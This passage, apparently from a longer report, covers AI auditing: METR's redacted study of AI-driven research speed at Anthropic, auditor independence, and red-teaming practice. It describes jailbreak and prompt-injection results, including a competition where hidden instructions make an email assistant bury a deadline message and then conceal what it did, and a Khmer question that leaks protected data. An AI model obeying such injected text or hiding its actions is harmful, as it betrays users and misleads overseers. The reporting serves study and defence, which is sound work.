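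Hardware attestation could give stronger evidence. A secure chip produces a signed record of the software it is running, which an auditor can compare with the approved version. The record would also have to cover the hidden prompt, filters and tools. Brundage and colleagues reserve attestation for AAL-4, along with tamper-evident logs and physical checks of the chips. In January 2026, they thought AAL-4 might be ready by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

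## How independent are the auditors?

METR takes no fee from the AI companies it assesses, and it has told readers when a company's evidence was inadequate. But it depends on those companies for access and for free use of their models, and they can often stop it from publishing the evidence behind its conclusions. Some of its staff also have friends at the companies. Firms that charge for audits also have an incentive to keep their clients happy.

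### METR's study of research speed at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also shared internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

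Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they said a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The main public evidence is a combined benchmark score, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the same data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

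METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can see the benchmark analysis, some interview remarks and the results of informal staff polls. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that they can't see the analysis of what might slow progress down. METR included a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss. It says the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, although it struggled to describe some of them without revealing the redacted information.

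These gaps matter because, by METR's account, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The study still gave the public a correction to Anthropic's own report that an auditor without inside access couldn't have made. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

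### Who may see the redacted evidence?

Anthropic told METR that it had removed confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. The reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research would help its rivals. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so an outsider can't tell how many would have been justified on safety grounds alone.

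A committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, calling the loss of verifiability a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by 11 December in a reply with the same title. Byrne has the better argument, because Anthropic's stated worry is about other developers, and sharing the report with a committee that keeps it secret wouldn't help them, although it could leak.

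Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them if there would have been no report without them, and he suggests that the US Congress subpoena the company. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing personally, had argued in September that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. The November study fits the description of opaque judgement fairly well, although METR tried to mark the gaps.

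### Control over publication

Anthropic's formal rights don't reliably indicate how much it will remove from an audit. It could veto publication of a METR review published on 20 October, or redact any part of it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they didn't change any conclusions during its review of their text. They had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report. In the November study, Anthropic made heavy use of its right to redact non-public information, probably because METR had seen much more sensitive material. Deeper access can therefore make the auditors' verdict better informed while leaving the public with a smaller share of the evidence for it.

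A developer's edits to an audit summary can be harder to spot than redactions. METR drafted the summary of its pre-release test of Claude Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic could then review and edit it. METR (2026) disclosed this and approved the final text, but readers can't tell from the summary what, if anything, Anthropic changed.

The main safeguard so far is METR's right to tell readers when redactions affected its findings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised in September that the company wouldn't redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable, though it would keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information.

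Two critics told Krywko that this isn't enough. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, said a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University who also runs a consultancy, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one".

Chiodo's standard seems too strict, because some details would help criminals. Anthropic cites this risk as one reason for using outside evaluators, who can study secret material and publish reasoned conclusions about it. Edwards's point is harder to answer, because "proprietary" could describe almost anything inside an AI company, and Anthropic decides what counts as proprietary.

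### Money and free computing

METR accepts no cash from AI companies for its assessments, but it does accept free tokens, the units in which companies sell the use of their models. In the November study, it used them mostly to analyse data. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of tokens for the Hugging Face investigation. METR says on its website that tokens from AI companies also support its research and engineering.

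Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that an evaluator that accepts a company's main product is not independent. The article, which is hostile to the whole arrangement, also traces METR's grants. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. It funded the organisation that METR grew out of, and later a programme at the research institute RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that Coefficient expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. Investors in Anthropic may therefore indirectly support its evaluator, but the grants are not evidence that anyone used them to influence a finding.

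Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. The free tokens fit poorly with that standard and may breach it. However, an evaluator may not be allowed to take confidential records elsewhere, so the company's own models may be the only practical way to analyse them. Every report should at least state the value of the tokens, as METR did for OpenAI.

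The test of independence is even harder for commercial evaluators to meet. Accenture, a consulting firm that also evaluates Anthropic, has partnered with Anthropic since December 2025 to help business customers adopt Claude.

### Access that a company can withdraw

During the November study, Anthropic could decline individual requests for information. Gyges argues that METR's staff also know that Anthropic can remove them altogether if they "don't play nice". Evaluators can take this into account even without an explicit threat. The Hugging Face investigators admitted that fear of discouraging future invitations had affected some of their judgement calls.

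METR's record counts against the strongest version of this criticism. In May 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, and concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this claim (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully.

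METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. Three months after this review, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access for the November study.

This suggests that an evaluator can criticise Anthropic and keep working there. But METR had agreed that the risk was very low, so its criticism did Anthropic little harm. Nobody yet knows what would happen if METR concluded that the company should delay an important model.

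A legal duty to have an audit would help auditors stay independent, because a company that dismissed one auditor would have to find another. The duty would be stronger if the company also had to explain the dismissal publicly. Illinois will require audits from 2028.

### The dispute over embedding

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. It also works in a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges, who quotes the disclosure, praises METR's candour but thinks it would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants.

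Embedding auditors could strengthen these ties. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk start going to staff drinks, and that criticism becomes difficult once "the staffers become almost your friends". Edwards called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture", in which a watchdog gradually adopts the outlook of the organisation it monitors.

Amodei considers employee-like access the key step in verifying any promise to slow down AI development, partly by analogy with bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges replies that bank supervisors have state power, whereas METR needs the AI company's permission to be there.

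Another weakness of the comparison is that even supervisors with legal powers can defer to the banks they oversee. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a Columbia University professor, to review its supervision. His 2009 report found that the New York Fed's supervisors had often been too deferential to banks, and staff described colleagues who worked inside banks coming to favor the banks' interests.

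Apollo Research, which itself sends evaluators into companies, also thinks that deep access is worth the risk. The limits it proposes mostly protect the company's secrets and do little to prevent friendships between evaluators and staff. Apollo is free to explain publicly how the terms of its access restricted its work, which is more useful because readers can then adjust how much they trust its findings.

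Chiodo's two positions conflict because auditors need to talk to staff to find out which documents matter, but they become friends with staff by talking to them for months. Auditors could reduce this conflict by rotating the embedded team and having colleagues who have never worked at the company approve the final report. This would not remove ties formed before the audit, so auditors need to disclose those too.

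Six embedded evaluators also can't watch everything, however impartial they are. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face is itself in early talks to evaluate Anthropic, but her point about repeatable tests is a good one, because people who can reproduce a result have much less need to trust the evaluator.

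### What happened in financial auditing

Auditors of company accounts have faced these pressures for much longer. In 2000 the US energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and several people had left Andersen to work for Enron. When one Andersen partner objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen took the partner off the account. Andersen approved accounts that hid large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in December 2001.

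The US Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and moved the job of hiring auditors from managers to a committee of the board. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects auditors and can punish them.

| | US listed company's accounts | AI company under the White House accord |
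|---|---|---|
| Reason for the audit | Federal law | A voluntary promise |
| Who chooses the auditor | A committee of independent directors | The company |
| Consulting for the same client | Mostly banned | No rule |
| Moving from the auditor to the client | One-year wait before certain senior jobs | No rule |
| Who inspects the auditor | PCAOB | No named body |

Companies still pay their auditors after these reforms, and poor audits remain common. In 2023, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46 percent of the audits inspected. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the overall rate is probably lower.

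Wirecard, a German payments company, shows a different weakness. It collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in Asian banks probably didn't exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee instead of checking the balances directly with a Singapore bank. Two months before the collapse, the rival firm KPMG reported after a special audit that it couldn't verify much of Wirecard's profit.

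Germany then tightened its rules, partly by limiting how long one firm can audit the same listed company. The limit brings in new auditors, but it doesn't make them check the company's claims with its bank. AI auditors should likewise seek evidence that the audited company didn't select. METR's November study depended almost entirely on data and staff that Anthropic provided, which was unavoidable for most of its questions. Where possible, an auditor could check this kind of data against another source, such as a cloud provider's records of how much computing power the company used.

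US listed companies must also announce a change of auditor and report any serious disagreements with the previous one. A similar rule would place little burden on AI companies and make it more embarrassing for them to withdraw an auditor's access.

### Would a payment pool work?

In a payment pool, companies pay into a common fund, and an independent body chooses and pays each company's auditor, so the auditor doesn't have to please the company to be hired again. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for METR and Apollo Research, say that alternatives to companies paying their own auditors urgently need to be explored.

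The best evidence comes from Gujarat, India, where factories normally hired and paid the firms that checked their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and three other economists changed this for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the economists made all these changes together, the experiment can't show how much the central fund contributed.

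Developers could afford a pool for AI audits. Even the smallest developer that Illinois's law covers, with revenue of $500 million, would spend only 0.2 percent of a year's revenue on an AAL-2 audit costing $1 million. Random assignment would be harder, because few organisations are qualified and some specialise in a single kind of risk. A pool would do little for METR, which already takes no fee and depends more on access and permission to publish. It would make more difference to the firms that companies are hiring under the White House accord.

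### Accreditation, cooling-off periods and inspection

Accreditation means a recognised body checks whether an auditor is competent and impartial. Brundage and colleagues propose several levels of certificate, with extra endorsements for specialists. Desai also wants auditors to disclose their commercial relationships before work begins, and warns about firms that assess controls they helped to design. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit if accreditation became the norm.

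An accreditor needs a standard to judge auditors by, but Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Accreditation would work better for established subjects such as information security. In less established subjects, introducing it too early could reward firms for good paperwork and shut out small research groups that are better at finding problems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

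A cooling-off period makes people wait before they move between an auditor and a company it audits. Brundage and colleagues want one in both directions, since an evaluator who hopes for a job at a company may go easy on it, and a former employee may end up judging work by old colleagues. This could shrink the pool of auditors, because many of the people who understand frontier models have worked at AI companies, including METR's founder, Beth Barnes, who came from OpenAI. Barring former employees from assessing their old company for a year or two would lose less expertise than barring them from joining an auditor at all.

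Inspecting the auditors seems the most valuable of these reforms. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB, with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. California's register of auditors will be much weaker, because registration isn't an endorsement of an auditor's work.

Such a body could also review redactions. If the law let its inspectors read the full version of a report like METR's, they could tell the public whether the redacted evidence supported the conclusions and whether the company had good reasons for hiding it. The inspectors would need the technical skill to judge the evidence, and many people with that skill already work for the companies or their auditors.

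## What do red teams and crowds find?

Hired red teams and organised crowds keep finding ways to make models produce hate speech, leak data or obey an attacker's hidden instructions. What they find depends heavily on what the organisers ask for and reward. Ordinary users complain most often about advice and software, which testers seldom test.

### How companies hire red teams

OpenAI has used outside red teams since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company runs them. Staff first decide which risks matter most, based on early test results and the new model's expected abilities, then look for testers with the right background. For GPT-4, OpenAI wanted people who understood natural science, cybersecurity and models that act autonomously or seek power.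 For DALL-E 3, it cared more about misinformation and biased images. The testers may be individual experts, academic groups or specialist firms, and they can suggest other risks once they start.

The company also chooses which version of the model the red team attacks. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but the results may be out of date by launch. The released product has all its filters and monitoring, but customers are already using it.

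OpenAI's briefing for testers usually covers the model's known abilities and limits, the existing safeguards, the priority risks and how to record results. Testers looking for unknown risks get open-ended instructions. In more structured exercises, OpenAI specifies the risks and the format of the findings.

Each tester records the prompts and answers, the type of problem, and a risk rating such as low, medium or high, with reasons. OpenAI's staff then decide whether the answer breaks an existing policy. If no policy covers it, they decide whether to write one or change how the model should behave. The company therefore decides what counts as a failure, whereas in an audit the auditor does.

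This arrangement has led to fixes. Testers found a way past DALL-E 2's block on sexual images, and OpenAI strengthened the block before release. Other testers noticed that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked to, and OpenAI built safeguards and a test for it. The company also turns testers' prompts into automated tests that it can run cheaply on later models.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend fair pay but give no rates. They mention another reward for testers, who see new models early and may gain an advantage in their own research or business. This reward could make testers reluctant to annoy the company, like the evaluators who depend on it for access.

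Some red-teamers are not specialists. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 17 people in or close to red-teaming in China, included engineers and product managers as well as in-house and outsourced testers. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites research showing that most employees who red-team know little about linguistics, culture, history, law or ethics, and that most testing is in English. A team like that may be good at getting past safeguards but still fail to recognise some insults.

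### Vague aims and missing instructions

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six exercises on systems such as GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. The aim was often as vague as finding "harmful" behaviour. Organisers published specific examples of failures in only half the cases and released the full set of attacks in only one. They usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what they spent on experts. The researchers thought offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk came close to "security theater", although they acknowledged companies might do more in private.

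Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions for red-team organisers. Before the exercise, organisers should state which version the testers will attack, what threat they are looking for and how much risk is acceptable. Afterwards, they should say who will see the report and who is responsible for the repairs. Answering these questions would make a red team more like an audit, but Feffer and colleagues cite an older warning from security researchers that people may share less about weaknesses if they treat a red team as an audit.

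Reporting has since improved, but unevenly. OpenAI's 2024 paper answers several of the questions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and attack methods, 38 of which relied on people. Some organisers published their full instructions, some withheld them to prevent misuse, and others mentioned red-teaming without describing the instructions.

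The missing instructions affect the results. The 2026 team took five real sets of instructions, had a language model rewrite them into 45 versions, and gave each version to an AI attacker, for a total of 22,500 attacks on five open-weight models. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1 percent with a definition of the harm and 18.7 percent without one. The choice of risk, such as physical or psychological harm, changed the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of model did.

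The examples and definitions belonged to particular sets of instructions, so other differences between the five sets may explain part of the effect. People may also respond to instructions differently from an AI attacker. Still, if one company reports an attack success rate of 15 percent and another reports 20, the second company's model may be no weaker, because its testers may just have had better instructions.

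### Assigning topics and groups

Testers with a free choice tend to gather around the same easy failures. One remedy is to give each of them a different assignment. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, describe a method from Google in which a program combines up to five instructions at random:

- a rule in the company's safety policy that the tester should get the model to break
- how hostile the attempt should be (low, medium or high)
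- a type of use, such as entertainment or looking up information
- a topic, which the tester picks before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a target group defined by race, gender or both

The researchers assigned tasks to testers at random. One tester might have to draw out stereotypes about Black women while using the model for entertainment, and another might have to get bad medical information from it with a mild approach. In January 2024, 225 testers held 8,360 conversations. The random assignment spread the attacks fairly evenly across groups, except where the researchers couldn't recruit enough people, such as non-binary people and Asian men.

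Two other people then judged each conversation. Medical professionals judged medical answers, fact-checkers judged answers on public affairs, and members of the targeted group usually judged hate speech and stereotypes. If the two judges' ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-step scale, a third person read their reasons and gave a separate verdict.

Judges from the targeted group found that the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50 percent of cases, compared with 41 percent for other judges. For stereotypes, the gap was only 44 to 41 percent and could be due to chance. Testers from the targeted group were not significantly better than other testers at making the model fail. A company that can't recruit widely for both jobs should therefore probably recruit widely for judges first.

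The researchers also compared STAR's conversations with samples from two earlier exercises, Anthropic's in 2022 and one at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023. They added conversations that real users had flagged as bad, and sorted everything into 20 topics. These are some of the topics, as shares of each sample:

| Topic | Anthropic, 2022 | DEF CON, 2023 | STAR, 2024 | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
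| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Image analysis and software | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Medicine and wellness | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% | 3.9% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Personal and financial data | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

STAR got testers to examine the areas the researchers chose, though it didn't clearly lead them to cover a wider range than open-ended instructions did.

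The last column is more worrying because nearly a third of the conversations that users flagged were about advice or recommendations, a topic that testers in all three exercises almost ignored. Part of the gap exists because STAR's testers couldn't upload files, as users of many real products can. But people who set out to break a chatbot evidently spend little time asking it for ordinary advice, so testers of the shopping assistant might never ask it which car seat to buy.

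### What large crowds have broken

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers in the US for Anthropic's exercise, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, which came to at least California's minimum wage if they finished two sets an hour. The workers made 38,961 attacks and rated about 35 percent of them as successful. In a sample that reviewers later sorted, the most common targets were discrimination, hate speech and violence.

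The 35 percent is hard to interpret because the workers graded their own attacks, and because they saw two answers at every turn and picked the worse one, which gave the model two chances to fail. When reviewers regraded 1,000 of the conversations, Ganguli and colleagues found only poor to fair agreement on which attacks had worked. The comparison between models is more useful. Models that Anthropic had trained with human ratings became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other types did not.

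The DEF CON event in August 2023 had far more people but gave each of them less time. In a White House post, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called it the first public event of its kind. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* reports that it lasted two and a half days and covered eight models and 21 topics, from hacking to misinformation. According to the *Generative Red Team Challenge Initial Data*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations, or about eight each. These totals measure participation, not the number of failures found. Park and colleagues report that participants got chatbots to ignore their safeguards and give instructions for illicit acts.

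### Singapore's multilingual tests

In November 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries, in fields such as linguistics and sociology, to test four models for cultural bias. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the experts first agreed on the most worrying kinds of bias in each country, such as caste in India. They then questioned the models as ordinary users would, without trying to trick them.

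Trained judges accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 answers that the experts flagged. In a later online round, 308 people flagged 3,104 answers and the judges accepted 1,887. The acceptance rate was about 60 percent in both rounds. It measures how often the judges agreed with the testers, not how often the models failed. Of the accepted cases from the first round, 26 percent involved gender bias, 23 percent race or religion, 23 percent region or nationality, and 19 percent wealth or class. Flattering questions were surprisingly effective at drawing out biased answers, for example when testers asked which South Korean province has the prettiest people.

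Regional languages produced 69 percent of the successes in the first round and English 31 percent. The timetable in the event report from the University of Tokyo (2024) allots two hours each to an English round and a multilingual round on the same day, so the difference isn't due to testers spending longer on their own languages. The result suggests that safeguards are weaker outside English. But the testers had already practised for two hours before the multilingual round, and IMDA acknowledges that their language skills influenced the result.

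In 2026 IMDA repeated the challenge with more than 80 people from 14 countries, who tried to get protected data out of simulated apps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) gives only initial observations, but one comparison shows how a shared language can help testers. A participant working in English needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques to get the data from one app. The same app released the data immediately in reply to a simple question in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. IMDA suggests that the app may not have recognised that the Khmer question was about protected information.

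An attack expert who didn't speak Khmer could easily have declared the app fairly secure. This comparison covers only one participant and one app, and someone who had already broken the app in English would have known what to look for. But the Khmer question required no special skill beyond knowing the language. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* reports that IMDA found the apps' weaknesses more pronounced in regional languages overall.

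### Attacks on agents

An agent that reads emails, web pages or code for its user may come across instructions that an attacker has hidden there. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people tried to make 13 models follow such instructions, for $40,000 in prizes. In one scenario, the attacker wanted an email assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. In nearly all the scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer also hid what it had done.

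Of 271,588 attack attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2 percent. Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools such as email or shopping services, at 4.8 percent, compared with 3.1 percent for agents that operated a computer screen and 2.5 percent for coding agents. Newer models have since come out, so the exact rates are out of date.

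A model with a low attack success rate can still have a serious problem. Attackers broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. At a rate of 0.5 percent, an attacker could expect about five of 1,000 such attacks to work. Real attackers would usually do worse than the contestants, who could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. They didn't study attackers who adapt over several turns.

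The competition also showed that attacks that work on one company's model often work on others. The researchers retried successful attacks on every model. Those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time, while none that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen model succeeded against Opus 4.5. A tester with limited time might therefore learn more from attacking the most resistant model.

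### Prizes, repeats and volunteers

Many successful attacks may exploit only a few weaknesses. The organisers of the agent competition removed exact copies of attacks, but not attacks that differed by a few words. One person contributed 63 nearly identical successful attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Counting these as 63 discoveries would be misleading, although the fact that nearly the same attack worked so widely is itself a discovery.

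A few people also tend to produce most of the attacks. In Anthropic's exercise, about 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80 percent of them. Some of these workers reused one sentence and changed a word or two each time, which made sense because they earned a fixed amount per set. STAR avoided this incentive by paying participants for their time at a local living wage.

Prizes can have the same effect as piece rates. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier agent competition that offered $171,800, partly based on how many successful attacks contestants made and how quickly they made them. KQED reported that at DEF CON in 2023, a contestant earned 20 points for getting a model to make a false claim about a historical political figure and 50 for getting it to show bias against a group. Contestants can see from such points what the organisers consider serious,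 but the points also draw them away from problems that earn no points.

Scoring can even produce an apparent finding. IMDA designed its scoring to favour single messages, because they are easier to turn into automated tests. It then reported that 86 percent of the successes in its first in-person round took a single message, and presented this as evidence that bias is easy to bring out, though some of that 86 percent must reflect the scoring.

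Organisers can instead reward only new discoveries, so that another version of a known failure earns nothing. A later DEF CON challenge asked participants to find flaws missing from the model card, a public description of what a model should and shouldn't do. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the winner's account, contrasts this with earlier hunts for one-off tricks.

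Volunteers and crowdworkers also don't represent the people who use the models. All of Anthropic's crowdworkers were in the US, and only one of the 115 who answered a survey identified as Hispanic. None of the 324 crowdworkers tried to make the models write harmful code, although the models had trained partly on code. Anthropic's own staff also found kinds of attack that weren't in the crowd's data, so when a crowd reports no failures of some kind, it may be because nobody looked for them.

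### The cost to testers

Red-teaming can harm the people who do it, because they have to think like attackers and read what the model produces. Ahmad and colleagues are especially worried about testers from marginalised groups. STAR found that members of a targeted group were more likely to recognise hate speech, which makes them useful testers and the harm harder to avoid.

Anthropic warned its workers about the content, let them choose topics they could tolerate and gave reviewers previews so they could skip conversations. Most people who gave feedback said they enjoyed the work and felt few negative emotions, but the reviewers' survey was optional, and anyone who found the work upsetting could have left before answering it. STAR's organisers built in rest and let people opt out of tasks.

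Automation reduces people's exposure to disturbing content but does not eliminate it. In a 2026 experiment by Feffer and colleagues, an AI model wrote all the attacks, but the researchers who checked the results still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm.

### Users who aren't trying to break anything

Everyday auditing, such as users' tests of Twitter's image-cropping program, doesn't require an organiser to brief the participants. But a company can't do much with scattered angry posts, which may leave out the prompt, the date or the product version.

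The WeAudit tool adds some structure to crowd auditing. Users explore a system, inspect its outputs, reflect on what might be wrong, and write a report that other users can discuss and verify. According to Park and colleagues, people who used it for several weeks found subtle failures that others had overlooked, and AI practitioners considered the reports good enough to act on. WeAudit covers image generators, so these findings are only indirect evidence about language models.

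The browser extension MonitrLLM collects similar evidence about chatbots. People use it to send in a ChatGPT conversation with a note on what they wanted and how it went, and a satisfaction rating from 1 to 5. *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which 26 US college students sent 206 reports. The researchers could analyse 194 of these, and counted a conversation as a failure only if the student's note or rating showed that it had missed its goal.

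The students gave an average rating of 4.19 out of 5, but 23 percent of the conversations failed. One student sent 16 follow-up messages, gave a rating of 4 and noted that about 10 percent of the answers were inaccurate. A company that looked only at the rating, or only at the length, would probably have counted this conversation as a success.

| Type of failure | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Misunderstood the request | 15 |
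| Student dissatisfied for no clear reason | 11 |
| Repeated attempts without a usable answer | 10 |
| Factual error or invention | 7 |
| Refusal or missing ability | 1 |
| Missing or unusable sources | 1 |

None of these findings resembles the hate speech or data leaks that red teams usually look for. Some were visible only to people who knew the subject. One student noticed that ChatGPT had taken section numbers from an older edition of a text, a mistake that looks normal to anyone without the current edition.

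Conversations with follow-up messages failed 30 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for those with a single message. People write again because the first answer was wrong, so follow-ups probably don't cause most of these failures. A company that treats long conversations as a sign of interest may be counting frustrated users as interested ones.

The study was small, and the students chose which conversations to report. Ojewale and colleagues had asked for ones worth reflecting on, so the 23 percent doesn't apply to ChatGPT use in general. The students may also have missed errors they didn't know enough to spot.

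### Bounties and legal protection

A bug bounty is an offer to pay outsiders who report a fault. Software companies have long used bounties to find security holes, and in 2021 Twitter opened one for bias in its image-cropping program. A bounty gives people a reason to report a problem privately instead of exploiting it. However, the company usually decides which faults qualify. A company offering a bounty for security holes would pay for a trick that makes the shopping assistant leak customers' addresses, but probably not for an invented car seat limit.

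Outsiders who test a model without an invitation risk being sued or losing their accounts, because the company's terms of use may forbid attacks even by researchers who want to help. This discourages careful researchers more than criminals. In 2026, Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models for the experiment on instructions. None replied, so the researchers left those models out and relied mostly on open-weight ones.

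*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue testers who act in good faith and follow agreed rules, or suspend their accounts. Researchers would no longer need to wait for a reply to each request. The idea is sound, but a company's promise can't bind a prosecutor, and someone independent would need to settle disputes over whether a tester had followed the rules.

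### Flaw reports

Even a tester with legal protection needs somewhere to send a finding. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues compare AI with software security, where researchers have established ways of reporting faults. They propose three changes:

- Testers would use a standard report that helps the company reproduce a flaw and judge how urgent it is.
- Companies would accept reports on a broad range of flaws and legally protect the people who send them.
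- A shared system would pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

The wheelchair user who notices that the shopping assistant keeps recommending desks that are too low could then report the problem instead of only posting about it. The report might give the date, questions, answers and product measurements. The marketplace could check whether its hidden prompt was at fault, and the developer could check the model. Other shops that license the same model would also hear about the problem.

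The agent competition's results support the shared system in particular. If an attack on one company's model works on most of the others, telling only that company leaves the other companies exposed. But sending the details to many companies makes a leak more likely, so the system would have to limit who sees the most dangerous reports.

A standard form also can't make a company act. OpenAI, for example, didn't respond to most of the Center for Countering Digital Hate's complaints. A reporting scheme would probably need a deadline for replies and a public record of unresolved reports.

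The agent competition's organisers decided in advance who would get the results. They gave each participating company the successful attacks on its own models, and AISI and CAISI the full data. They hope to repeat the competition every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models, which would help outsiders see whether the companies' defences are improving.

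## What changes when people and AI models audit together?

People who aren't security experts report more failures in a chatbot and try more kinds of attack when AI models help them. They also tend to accept a model's labels and draft reports with little change, which makes it harder to tell whose judgement a finding reflects. AI models can run the whole test conversation themselves, but the scores depend heavily on which model acts as auditor and what it has read.

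### Who does which job?

An audit involves proposing a test, judging the answer, writing up the finding and deciding whether it matters, and tools differ in how much of this work AI models do. AdaTest++, a tool from 2023, suggests test questions, and a person judges the answers. In the Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC) workflow, which Park and colleagues built for shopping assistants, AI models help with everything except the final decision. In Petri, a tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, AI models handle the conversation and the scoring.

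| Job | AdaTest++ | HAAC | Petri |
|---|---|---|---|
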